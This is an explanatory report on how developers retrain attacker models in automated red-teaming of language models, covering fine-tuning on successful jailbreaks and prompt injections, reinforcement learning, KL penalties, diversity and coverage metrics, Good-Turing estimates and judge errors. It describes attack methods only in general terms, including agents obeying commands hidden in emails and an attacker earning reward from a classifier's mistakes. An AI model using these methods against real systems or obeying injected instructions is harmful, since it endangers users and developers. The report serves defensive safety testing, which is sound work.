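# How to retrain the attacker in automated red-teaming: fine-tuning on successes, reinforcement learning and diversity bonuses

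## The red-team loop and the attacker's update

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find inputs that make it fail. A large language model might give an answer that helps with a crime, or an agent might obey a command hidden in an email it was only supposed to summarise. Security researchers call the first kind of attack a jailbreak and the second a prompt injection. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), the aim is to find as many different ways to break the system as possible, so that developers can fix them before releasing the final version.

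People used to do nearly all red-teaming by hand, which is slow. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) write in *MART* that it usually takes dozens to hundreds of annotators writing prompts over several iterations. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) suggest that human red-teaming may be nearing saturation, especially on the company's Gemini models, even though a capable automated attacker still succeeds. In automated red-teaming, one language model, the attacker, writes prompts meant to make another model, the target, fail. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, decides whether the target's answer counts as a failure. Perez and colleagues trained attackers of this kind in 2022, and most of the work since then has gone into the update rule, the procedure by which the developer uses the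 judge's verdicts on a batch of prompts to improve the attacker.

### One round of the loop

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a Microsoft study, uses a simple version of the loop. The attacker, an open model with 14 billion parameters, receives 96 harmful requests from a public list. For each request, it writes 16 prompts meant to make the target comply, which gives 1,536 attacks. The target, a smaller open model, answers each prompt, and the judge marks whether each attack succeeded.

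The training code then updates the attacker by comparing the 16 attacks on each request, making the ones that worked more likely and the rest less likely. It drops any group in which all 16 worked or none did, because there is no difference between them to learn from. It then draws up to 512 of the remaining attacks at random and adjusts the attacker once, and the adjusted attacker writes the next 1,536 attacks.

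The target may also be retrained after every second attacker update. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, an earlier study with the same schedule, Tava (2026) describes turning each successful attack into a training pair that favours a short refusal over the harmful answer. Pairs built from harmless requests are added so that the target doesn't learn to refuse those too. A refusal isn't enough against prompt injection. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that the user's task is legitimate in these attacks, so the target has to ignore the planted instruction and still finish the task with the rest of the data.

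Other loops vary the steps but keep roughly the same order. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 2026) adds a model that invents the goals, runs only 48 attacks a round, and removes near-duplicates before training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's large attacker for prompt injection, which can try drafts on the target and revise them before submitting one. A separate check gives zero reward to any attack that breaks the rules of the scenario, for instance by editing text that a real outsider could not touch. Papers also count rounds differently. In Tava, for example, two attacker updates and one target update make a single round. Here a round is one cycle of generating attacks, judging them and updating the attacker, the target or both.

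### Why retrain the attacker

A developer could skip the update and ask a strong model for attacks, with its earlier attempts and their results in the prompt. This works to a degree, but *Red-TTT* (2026) argues that a model with frozen weights can benefit from feedback only to the extent that it can use an ever longer context.

How much training adds depends on the starting model. In the three runs of Tava's earlier study, which used small models, the untrained attacker's first attempt worked on 0 to 4 percent of the held-out requests. After 24 updates, it worked on 58 to 81 percent, against the same unpatched target. OpenAI's comparison started from a much stronger baseline. Wallace and colleagues tested ten data-theft scenarios and found that the untrained GPT-5.5 kept pace with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the hard ones, where GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

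A second reason to retrain the attacker is that the target gets patched. Once the target resists last week's attacks, an attacker that can only write those attacks is no longer useful, and the patched model may have acquired new weaknesses. Ge and colleagues designed their multi-round scheme to address this. The best evidence again comes from GPT-Red's controlled experiments. Targets trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust on held-out tests than targets trained against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could query the target and refine its drafts.

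### Why one kind of success is not enough

The obvious score for an attacker is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of goals, for which the judge records a failure. But Damianakis and Psounis (2026) observe in *AutoPI* that ASR doesn't measure how many different ways there are to break a target. They cite results from ASPIRE, another automated red-teaming system, where a search that only refined successful attacks reached an ASR of 45.5 percent and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that only looked for new attacks reached 40.0 percent and found 81.

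For a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, the second search is more useful. An outsider needs only one method that works, so a target is only as robust as it is against the method it handles worst. A test that leaves out some methods can overstate robustness but never understate it. The error can be large. In a Google test that Damianakis and Psounis report, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack in 60 percent of scenarios against an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts, but in only 36 percent when the attacker had to use one particular technique, so the freer attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

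Diversity matters even more when the attacks become training data. He et al. ran two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and retrained a separate copy of it on each attacker's successes. They then tested both copies on three attacks that neither had seen. PISmith had the higher attack success rate during training, 68.75 percent against 33.39 percent, yet the model retrained on its attacks did worse. The strongest unseen attack hijacked that model on 47.5 percent of tasks, against 27.5 percent for the model retrained on RL-Hammer's attacks. As a partial explanation, He et al. suggest that both attackers kept rephrasing a few strategies, so the extra successes added nothing new to the target's training.

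This result is good evidence that a higher ASR need not give a better patch, but much weaker evidence for how large the penalty is. The percentages stand for 19 and 11 tasks out of 40 (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*), and simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model on all 40. PISmith and RL-Hammer also differ in more than the variety of what they find. Still, the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups, and it fits what others have seen. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker settled on a few framings, which the paper gives as a possible reason why the target trained alongside it struggled with other kinds of jailbreaks.

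An attack family is a group of attacks that share a strategy, even if their wording differs. An attacker's coverage is the share of existing failures that it has found. Attackers usually lose coverage through mode collapse, in which they concentrate on a few families while others would still succeed. ASR still matters, because varied attacks are useless if they all fail.

### The attacker as a probability distribution

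A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An attacker with a fixed instruction therefore defines a probability distribution over prompts, writing some often, some rarely and most practically never. These probabilities always add up to one, so an update that makes one attack family more likely has to make something else less likely, which causes much of the trouble with update rules.

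Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen texts. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that texts like the chosen ones become more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy. The policy writes an attack, the attack receives a number called the reward, and training makes attacks with higher rewards more probable. A success-only reward depends only on whether, or how badly, the target failed.

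Without a constraint, such training can move the attacker far from its original distribution, sometimes until its text no longer resembles language. Many update rules therefore include a KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence penalty, which discourages the attacker's distribution from moving away from that of a reference model, usually the attacker before training. The exact divergence is the average, over prompts written by the current attacker, of the logarithm of the ratio between each prompt's probability under the current attacker and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The penalty's weight is adjustable. Tava uses 0.005 and Liu and colleagues use 0.02, in somewhat different formulas. A heavy penalty keeps the attacker close to its original distribution, which preserves its variety but also its low success rate.

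The last tool is the sentence embedding. A separate model turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists, and the distance between two lists is used to measure how different two attacks are. Whether that distance reflects a change of strategy or only of topic and wording is a separate problem.

### What an update rule has to settle

After a round, the developer has a set of attacks with verdicts and must decide which ones the attacker will learn from. Ge and colleagues keep only the prompts whose answers score below a safety threshold, and pair each with the earlier prompt that inspired it, so that the attacker learns to turn one working attack into another. Under Tava's rule, the attacker also learns from failures, since a failed attack loses probability whenever a sibling succeeded.

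The two methods also optimise different quantities. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the kept prompts, while reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which can include more than the verdict. The reward in *TriPlay-RL* (2026), for example, combines the judge's score of the target's answers with a term for meaning and a penalty for lack of diversity.

The attacker's weights don't have to change. *AutoPI* uses an untrained model to work through a published catalogue of injection techniques. Among the earlier systems that *ARES* (2026) compares, one adds successful prompts to the attacker's instructions as examples, while another fine-tunes the attacker on new successes every round. *AutoRISE* (2026) instead has an agent rewrite the code of the attack strategy.

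If the attacker's weights do change, the developer has to choose which weights to start from, both in the first round and in each later one. For the first round, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, while He and colleagues start the attacker from the target's own weights. Liu and colleagues chose an open model that others had already trained not to refuse, because a model that declines to write attacks is a poor attacker. After each round, training can continue from the latest attacker, as Ge and colleagues do, or restart from the original weights, as *Red-TTT* does for each new harmful request.

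The last choice is which target to score attacks against. It can be a frozen model, the latest patched version, or a collection of models, as in GPT-Red. This choice affects the others, because patching the target changes which prompts count as successes and hence which data the attacker gets.

### Four attack families

A small invented example lets us compare update rules by calculation. Suppose every attack belongs to one of four families, A, B, C and D. The untrained attacker favours A, the least effective family, and seldom writes D, the most effective.

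| Family | Share of attacks | Success rate | Successes in 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 90 |
| C | 20% | 40% | 80 |
| D | 10% | 60% | 60 |
| All | 100% | 31% | 310 |

The numbers don't come from an experiment, and the calculations that use them, here and later, are this report's own. The overall ASR is 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 31 percent.

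The attacker with the highest possible ASR in this example writes only D. It scores 60 percent, nearly double the starting figure, but has found only one of the four weaknesses. If the developer then patches D completely, the attacker's ASR drops to zero and the target looks safe, although C still works 40 percent of the time. A milder collapse does similar damage. If A's share falls from 40 percent to 1 percent, a batch of 1,000 attacks contains about two successful examples of A instead of 80, which is very little to train a patch on.

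The example assumes four fixed families and that every attack within a family works equally often. In practice, the boundaries between families are unclear, and Tava's labelling program had to give a single label even to a prompt that combined several techniques. New families also appear during training, and GPT-Red's more intricate strategies emerged only late. Because its families are fixed, the example can show how an attacker loses a family but not how it invents a new one.

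It also assumes that the judge makes no errors. Liu and colleagues found that their judge, a strong commercial model, sometimes recorded a violation when none had occurred. Such errors may be more common for some attacks than for others. If a judge wrongly counted a quarter of A's failed attacks as successes, A's measured success rate would rise from 20 to 40 percent, and any rule based on the judge's verdicts would treat A and C as equally successful.

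The target stays fixed unless the text says otherwise, so the four success rates are the same in every round. Patching the target would change them. If the patch for D came while the attacker still had its starting shares, overall ASR would fall from 31 to 25 percent even though the attacker hadn't changed.

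## Telling new failures from repeated ones

An attacker that sends the same working prompt a thousand times has an ASR of 100 percent but has found only one failure, because ASR is calculated from the judge's verdicts and ignores the text of the attacks. Counting successes by scenario helps only a little. Damianakis and Psounis report ASR@k, the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first k attempts works, so repeated successes within a scenario don't raise the score. But an attacker can still reach 100 percent by using one technique in every scenario. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that many evaluations report success with too little attention to novelty and category coverage, which makes it hard to tell a broadly safer model from one that only fits a known test suite.

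Counting new failures requires a rule for when two successful attacks count as the same failure. Two prompts can use the same strategy in different words, or similar words on different topics, and existing measures differ mainly in which kind of similarity they use.

### Wording and embeddings

Self-BLEU uses only the wording. BLEU, a score from machine translation, is based on the share of a text's short word sequences that also occur in a set of reference texts. Take "please write a short story" and "please write a long story". The first has four two-word sequences, and two of them occur in the second, so the overlap at that length is one half. The full score combines several lengths and corrects for very short texts. Self-BLEU scores each prompt against the others in the same set:

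self-BLEU = average over all prompts x of BLEU(x, the other prompts)

*Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the attacker's prompts overlap in sequences of two to five words. It subtracts the overlap score from one, so a higher number means more variety.

By this measure, one prompt translated into ten languages would look very diverse, and ten different strategies would look alike if they all quoted the same long request. The score also depends on the size of the set, because each additional prompt gives the others more text to match. Hong and colleagues therefore drew 100 subsets of 100 prompts each and averaged their scores, so that an attacker with many successes isn't at a disadvantage.

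Embeddings are supposed to capture meaning. If u and v are the embeddings of two prompts, their cosine similarity is the dot product of u and v divided by the product of their lengths. The usual diversity score averages the distance over all pairs:

mean cosine distance = average over all pairs of 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Two embeddings that point in the same direction have distance 0, and two at right angles have distance 1.

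The average distance between pairs of prompts doesn't show how many different prompts an attacker has found. If an attacker alternates between two fixed prompts whose distance is 1, about half of all pairs in a large batch are identical, so the average is about 0.5. An attacker that produces a thousand different prompts, each 0.5 from every other, gets about the same score.

It is also unclear which differences between prompts the distance measures. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found that an attacker's prompts could be fairly far apart in cosine distance and still stay within a single kind of harm. The six example prompts they print from one such attacker all ask how to find out where somebody lives. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) also warns that diverse embeddings do not guarantee diverse attack styles or risk categories.

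The embedding model matters too. Tava uses bge-large-en-v1.5, while *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses the smaller all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A distance of 0.2 under one may not mean the same as 0.2 under the other, and the two might rank a pair of attackers differently. A ranking that holds under only one embedding model is weak evidence about the attackers' strategies.

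A diversity score also depends on which prompts are included in the average. Variety among failed attacks is easy to produce and not worth much. In one of the tests by Hong and colleagues, an attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had high embedding diversity, but few of its prompts drew answers that the judge scored as strongly toxic. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* avoids this problem by measuring diversity only among successful attacks, and separately for each goal, so that a varied list of goals doesn't make the attacker look varied. On that measure, the untrained model's successes were slightly more diverse than those of the best of the trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, though, the more successful ones also tended to be more diverse, so more success doesn't always mean less variety.

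### Categories and techniques

Yun and colleagues proposed categorical distance as a replacement for distance between sentence embeddings. A safety classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, assigns each prompt to one of 11 hazard categories, such as privacy or hate, or to a twelfth category for harmless prompts. Each label becomes a list of twelve numbers, with a 1 in the position of the prompt's category and 0 everywhere else (a one-hot vector). The score is the mean cosine distance between these lists. Since two prompts have distance 0 if they share a category and 1 if they don't, it equals the share of pairs that mix categories:

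mean categorical distance = mixed pairs / all pairs

Ten prompts form 45 pairs. If eight prompts belong to one category and two to another, 8 × 2 = 16 pairs contain a prompt from each category. If each of those pairs scores 1 and every other pair scores 0, the mean is 16/45, or about 0.36, no matter how much the wording varies.

A weakness of this measure is that it mostly reflects how evenly the attacker spreads its prompts across categories, and a rare discovery hardly changes it. If one of the two minority prompts in the same set of ten moved to a third category, the attacker would have found a new kind of harm, but the score would rise only to 17/45, or 0.38. If one of the eight moved to the existing second category instead, the score would rise to 21/45, or 0.47, although the attacker would have found nothing new.

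Hazard categories also describe what the target did wrong but not how the attacker caused it. Ten role-play prompts about ten kinds of harm would get a perfect score, even though they all belong to one attack family.

A count of distinct successful strategies is closer to what a developer needs. Damianakis and Psounis define technique coverage as

coverage = techniques with at least one success / techniques in the catalogue

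The PIATLAS catalogue divides prompt injections into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The same procedure labels every attacker's successes afterwards, using only the text, so an attacker gets credit for the techniques that appear in its attack, regardless of which ones it was told to use. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, AutoPI succeeded with over 90 percent of the techniques against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. None of the attackers it was compared with exceeded 65 percent.

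AutoPI has an advantage in measured coverage because it writes its attacks from the same catalogue used to measure it. Damianakis and Psounis address this with two checks. They compare attackers at equal numbers of successes, since coverage grows with each success, and they compute embedding diversity after masking the goal in each attack. Neither check can detect a technique missing from the catalogue.

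Coverage also gives a fluke the same weight as a dependable method. To show how much the successes differ from one another, Damianakis and Psounis add the average Jaccard distance between their sets of techniques:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (techniques in both attacks) / (techniques in either attack)

If one attack uses techniques 1 and 2 and another uses 2 and 3, they share one of three techniques, so the distance between them is 2/3.

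The choice of what to count can change the conclusion. ASPIRE counts combinations of a consequence, a method and an environment, so an old method that works in a new environment is a new vulnerability. Damianakis and Psounis cite its results for three defences. MELON removed 18.8 percent of the distinct vulnerabilities, PI-Guard 12.5 percent and Spotlighting 7.3 percent, but none of them reduced the number of methods that worked. PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate the most, so ranking the defences by that measure would have put it ahead of MELON.

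### Diversity relative to the untrained attacker

To follow one attacker through training, a developer needs a baseline. Tava uses the attacker's own starting point. The attacker writes eight prompts for each of 26 goals, and a simple filter removes refusals and prompts of unusable length. For each goal, d is the mean cosine distance between the remaining prompts. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is then

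ADR = sum over goals of d for the trained attacker / sum over the same goals of d for the untrained attacker

At 1, the attacker has kept its original spread, and at 0.75 it has lost a quarter.

An attacker that starts with two tricks and keeps both also scores 1, so a high ADR doesn't imply broad coverage. A low ADR doesn't always mean poor coverage either, because an attacker that settles on the best strategy for each goal varies its attacks less within each goal, even if it uses a different strategy for each. The calculation also includes failed attacks. Tava counts a low ADR as a loss of diversity only if the attacker still works, and one condition for that is a rise of at least ten percentage points in the share of goals that its first attempt breaks.

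Attack length is a confounder. Among the untrained attackers' prompts in Tava, the mean distance was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. Prompts got longer during training, roughly doubling in length in two of the three runs, so some of the fall in ADR could come from length alone. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the final values were 0.68 to 0.72 instead of 0.61 to 0.63, so the loss of diversity looks smaller but doesn't go away. This correction is incomplete because the longest band has no upper limit, and in two runs at least 92 percent of the later pairs fell into it.

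### Comparing one round with earlier ones

A batch of attacks can be varied and still contain nothing new. Suppose an attacker uses attack families A and B in the first round, C and D in the second, and A and B again in the third. The three batches are equally diverse, so only a comparison with the earlier rounds shows that the third contains nothing new.

The comparison that takes the least effort is to replay old attacks on the patched target. If they still work, the patch has failed, and the attacker's next success may well be an old one. If they no longer work, the target resists those prompts, though perhaps only in that wording, and the attacker may still find other attacks that succeed. Yun and colleagues retrained targets on prompts from REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. Those targets blocked 99.98 percent of REINFORCE's attacks on average, but only 62.85 percent of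 the attacks from a GFlowNet, an attacker that learns to write prompts with probability proportional to their reward.

When both the attacker and the target change, a falling attack success rate (ASR) could mean a better target or a worse attacker. Tava therefore scores every version of the attacker against the original, unpatched target, so that only the attacker changes.

To detect discoveries, the developer has to compare each new success with all the earlier ones. One way is to measure the distance to the nearest stored success:

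novelty of x = 1 − highest cosine similarity between x and any stored success

The average distance would be misleading, since an exact copy of one old attack can still be far from most of a varied stock. The developer also has to choose a cutoff. Tava treats prompts with a similarity above 0.95 as near-duplicates when comparing attacks within a goal, but points out that paraphrases of the same template can fall below it. Technique labels are a useful second check. A success that resembles an old one may still matter, because if an old attack works again after a later patch, the target has lost some of its protection. Such cases are worth counting separately from discoveries.

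Pooling all rounds has the opposite problem. Hong and colleagues compute their scores from every prompt the attacker wrote during training. This is reasonable if the goal is to produce a data set of attacks, but the attacker at the end of training may write a much narrower range of prompts than the pooled set contains.

### Cross-attack tests

A cross-attack test compares two attack methods without having to define similarity. The developer patches one copy of the target with method A's successes and another with method B's, then attacks each copy with the other method. If A's attacks break the copy patched with B's successes, but B's attacks fail on the copy patched with A's, then A has found failures that B's data don't protect against, and B adds little.

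For each method, Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 prompts, had the target write refusals to them, and trained a copy of the target on those prompts and refusals. In their headline comparison, one method's attacks succeeded 31.28 percent of the time on the copy trained against the other method, while the other method's attacks succeeded 0.07 percent of the time on the copy trained against the first. They present this as a ratio of about 440. The two percentages are more informative than the ratio, which would fall below 200 with one more success per thousand attacks in the weaker direction.

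A report should give results for the unpatched target alongside those for the patched ones. In the same experiments, two of the six sets of attacks failed about 98 percent of the time before any patching. One set came from a model given five examples and the other from a model fine-tuned on published prompts. Blocking these attacks is little evidence that patching worked, but they still count fully in a patched target's average defence rate.

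Separate runs can also differ so much that their average describes none of them. Yun and colleagues patched Gemma 3 4B with the GFlowNet's data and attacked it with a method that has a novelty bonus. They report an average defence rate of 66.67 percent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.14, which is consistent with the target blocking every attack in two runs and none in the third. The figures for the unpatched target suggest that the attacks failed in one run even before the patch, so the patch probably made the difference in only one of the three.

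A target can also pass every cross-attack test by refusing everything. Yun and colleagues checked one retrained target on six general benchmarks, including arithmetic and science questions, and found little change, but these benchmarks don't directly test whether it now refuses harmless requests. Tava does test this, with 56 harmless prompts. Cross-attack results also depend on how well the target generalises from each set of training examples, so they measure the attacks' value as training data, which is only partly a matter of variety. For a developer who wants to patch a model, that value may be more useful to know than variety.

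### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct failures found so far against the number of queries to the target. The curve rises while the attacker finds new failures and goes flat when it only repeats old ones. The table, again calculated for this report, compares two attackers in the four-family example. A family counts as found after the attacker's first success in it.

| | Untrained attacker | Attacker that writes only D |
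|---|---|---|
| ASR | 31% | 60% |
| Families found after 3 attacks, on average | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| After 10 attacks | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| After 50 attacks | 3.9 | 1.0 |

The attacker with the higher ASR is ahead for the first three attacks and then finds nothing new. Damianakis and Psounis report ASR for increasing numbers of attempts. Their curve looks similar, but it rises whenever the attacker breaks another scenario, even with a technique that has already worked elsewhere.

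The slope of a discovery curve is the chance that the next attack finds a new failure. For the untrained attacker in the example, it falls from 31 percent at the first attack to about 0.6 percent after 50. A developer who doesn't know the true shares and success rates can still estimate the slope from the failures seen so far.

### Estimating the chance of a new failure

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the standard method while working on the German Enigma ciphers, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate needs only the number of singletons, meaning kinds of item that have occurred exactly once:

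chance that the next item is new ≈ singletons / items seen

Suppose an attacker has produced 200 successes, and 12 of them are each the only example of their kind. The chance that the next success will be of a new kind is then about 12/200, or 6 percent.

This works because a success taken out of the 200 would be new to the other 199 only if none of them is of the same kind, which is true of exactly the 12 singletons. The singletons' share is therefore a fair estimate of the chance of something new after 199 successes, and one more success makes little difference. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the size of this bias, which shrinks in proportion to one over the number of successes. Random variation matters more. The count of 12 could easily have been 9 or 15, so the 6 percent estimate means roughly 4 to 8 percent.

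The figure applies to the next success, but a developer usually budgets by the attack, and most attacks may fail. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* adapts the estimate to searches in which only some items are interesting. It divides the number of interesting items seen exactly once by the total number of requests. If the 200 successes took 1,000 attacks, the estimated chance that the next attack reveals a new failure is 12/1,000, or 1.2 percent. At that rate, the developer should expect to run about 83 attacks to find the next new failure. The paper uses such estimates to decide which of several sources to query next, and a developer with several attackers could use them to decide which one to run.

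The estimate assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states in its definition. Retraining the attacker changes the distribution, so after each update the developer would have to freeze the attacker, sample a batch, and calculate a new estimate. Attackers that revise their drafts after seeing the target's answers violate the assumption even within a batch.

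The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a kind. If every change of wording makes a new kind, almost every success is a singleton and the estimate is close to 100 percent. If only the example's four families count as kinds, it soon drops to zero. The estimate also covers only what this attacker is likely to find. It is zero for the attacker that writes only D, even though three other families still work.

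The Good-Turing estimate doesn't seem to be a standard measure in red-teaming. Damianakis and Psounis, Tava, Yun and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues don't include it in the metrics they define. The species analogy is established in ordinary software testing, where *STADS* (2018) treats the search for bugs as a search for undiscovered species. Red-teaming studies that already label their successes could add the estimate with almost no extra work.

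### Judge errors that look like discoveries

A failure that the judge records by mistake often looks new, because it appears where no real attack would have produced one. Hong and colleagues report that their attacker found 196 prompts that drew toxic answers from Llama 2, a 2023 chat model that had produced none on an existing test. In their first printed example, someone asks about becoming a doctor, and the model politely replies that a language model can't become one. The toxicity classifier gave this answer a 94 percent probability of being toxic. The other three examples in the table are just as mild. Hong and colleagues count these answers as successes, but they look more like mistakes by the classifier.

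This also casts some doubt on the paper's comparison with people. Sixteen participants wrote 100 prompts, and none of the prompts drew an answer that the classifier scored above 50 percent. But the participants were trying to provoke toxic answers, while the attacker earned reward for high classifier scores, however it got them.

Categorical distance has a related problem when the classifier that gives the reward also assigns the categories, as in Yun and colleagues' work. Their examples of successful attacks from different categories include an ordinary question about treating tetanus, which the classifier labelled as specialised advice. A mistake like this adds both a success and a category. If the prompt then goes into the training data, the target learns to refuse a reasonable medical question.

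The Good-Turing estimate is especially sensitive to such errors. Suppose six of the 200 successes are false, and each is one of a kind. They are only 3 percent of the successes but half of the 12 singletons. Removing them lowers the estimate from 6 percent to about 3 percent (6/194). The developer can focus the checking on the singletons, since a person can read 12 answers in a few minutes.

### Equal budgets

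An attacker that gets more attempts will usually find more failures, so a comparison should give each attacker the same number. Yun and colleagues gave each reinforcement learning method the same number of reward queries. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* also matches the number of queries.

Attackers that make the same number of queries can use very different amounts of compute. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that, with training included, one attempt by AutoPI takes 0.6 GPU-seconds, while one attempt by the three attackers they compare it with takes 2.9 to 14.5, or roughly 5 to 24 times as much. Their main comparison therefore gives every attacker the same total compute. However, counting all the training compute in a single evaluation puts trained attackers at a disadvantage, because a developer can train one once and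 use it on many targets.

Damianakis and Psounis took the coverage figures from runs separate from that comparison. Each attacker made as many attempts as time and compute allowed, so the gap between 90 and 65 percent wasn't measured at equal numbers of attempts. AutoPI also stopped at its first success in each scenario to save attempts, so it never tried the remaining techniques there. Stopping early raises the number of broken scenarios per query and lowers the number of techniques found, so two runs of the same attacker with the same budget are comparable only if they use the same stopping rule.

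## Fine-tuning the attacker on its own successful prompts

The simplest way to retrain an attacker is to fine-tune it on the prompts that worked. After the judge marks a batch, the developer keeps the successful prompts, removes near-duplicates and fine-tunes the attacker on the rest. The retrained attacker then writes the next batch. Perez and colleagues trained one of their 2022 attackers on successful prompts. Later versions of the method differ mainly in how they find successful prompts and which ones they keep.

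The fine-tuning step uses maximum likelihood, the usual objective for training language models:

loss = − average over the kept prompts x of log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x. Lowering the loss makes the kept prompts more probable as a group. The judge's verdicts affect the loss only by determining which prompts enter the average. The method is called rejection sampling, a term from statistics for drawing candidates from one distribution and discarding some so that the rest follow another.

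Training is stable because each round is an ordinary fine-tuning run on a fixed set of texts. The texts can come from any source, including the logs of an earlier campaign, human red-teamers, or another method such as a GFlowNet. Most reinforcement learning methods instead need fresh prompts from the current attacker. The drawback of fine-tuning on successes is that the attacker learns nothing from failed attacks, even if they make up 95 percent of the total.

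### How the shares of the families change

In the ideal case, the batch is so large that chance plays no part, and the attacker learns to write exactly the mix of prompts that the developer kept. A family's share of the successes is then its new share of the attacks:

new share = old share × success rate / ASR

In the four-family example, D supplies 60 of the 310 successes, so its share rises from 10 to 19 percent. Each further round multiplies by the success rate again:

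share after k rounds ∝ starting share × (success rate)^k

The formula uses ∝, "proportional to", because the shares must be scaled to add up to one. The table gives the results, which were calculated for this report.

| Rounds | A | B | C | D | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 31% |
| 1 | 26% | 29% | 26% | 19% | 36% |
| 3 | 7% | 18% | 28% | 47% | 46% |
| 5 | 1% | 7% | 19% | 73% | 54% |
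| 10 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 96% | 59% |

A family's share grows only while its success rate is above the attacker's current ASR. C's success rate stays at 40 percent, so its share grows for two rounds, then starts to shrink once the rest of the attacker has improved enough to raise the ASR above 40 percent.

The gain in ASR from one round equals the variance of the success rate across attacks, divided by the ASR. In the first round that is 0.0149 / 0.31, or about 5 percentage points. As D comes to dominate, the variance falls and so does the gain. The last five rounds in the table add only 6 points of ASR, but they cut C from 19 to 3 percent and nearly eliminate B. So a developer who stops only when the ASR levels off has lost most of the coverage by then.

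Filtering also turns out to be a form of KL-penalised optimisation. Let p be a family's share under the new attacker, p₀ its starting share and s its success rate, and consider this objective:

average of log s − (1/k) × KL divergence from the starting attacker

The divergence is the average of log(p / p₀). Combining the logarithms turns the objective into −1/k times the average of log(p / (p₀ × s^k)). Apart from a constant, this is −1/k times the divergence between the attacker's shares and shares proportional to p₀ × s^k. The objective is therefore highest when the attacker's shares are proportional to p₀ × s^k, and k rounds of filtering produce those same shares.

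So five rounds correspond to a penalty weight of 0.2 and ten rounds to 0.1. Repeated fine-tuning imposes a KL penalty even if the developer never sets one, and the penalty weakens with every round. These weights aren't comparable with Tava's 0.005, because here the reward is the logarithm of the success rate. On that scale, raising the success rate from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as raising it from 30 to 60 percent, and a prompt that never works disappears after one round.

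### Losing a family by chance

A finite batch can eliminate a family that sometimes works, even though the formula always keeps its share above zero. Suppose a family makes up 1 percent of attacks and succeeds 20 percent of the time. Each attack then has a 0.2 percent chance of being a success from that family, so a batch of 500 has a 37 percent chance (0.998^500) of containing no such success. In that case the family gets no training data, and an attacker that fitted its data perfectly would never use it again. The developer would need about 1,500 attacks for a 95 percent chance of at least one success from the family.

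Family A soon reaches this point. If its share follows the ideal path, the chance that a batch of 500 contains no success from A is 30 percent after five rounds and 64 percent after six. Luck can also favor one of two families that work equally well. In the ideal case their relative shares stay constant, but in a small batch one will happen to get more successes, and the next batch starts from the new shares.

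A language model still gives the old prompts some probability after fine-tuning on others, and going back to the starting weights restores the rest. But the attacker may write prompts from the old family so rarely that the developer never sees one again.

### Theory from generative models

The same mathematics appears in research on models that learn from their own output. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study image generators that are repeatedly retrained on users' favourites from sets of K candidates. They assume that a candidate x wins with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r is a reward. For very large K, they show that t rounds of retraining amount to maximising reward with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. Setting r to the logarithm of the success rate gives the attacker's rule,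 and with a simple pass/fail filter the result holds without a large K.

They also prove that the model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as at the start. For an attacker, this means only the most effective family of attacks survives, or several if they are exactly tied.

Their experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they kept 2,500 of the 50,000 images the model generated. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes, as expected. In a second experiment, more relevant to red-teaming, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it predicted, so they did not deliberately favour any class. The class proportions still became more and more uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some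 classes than others. A judge that recognises some kinds of harm more readily than others could narrow an attacker's output in the same way.

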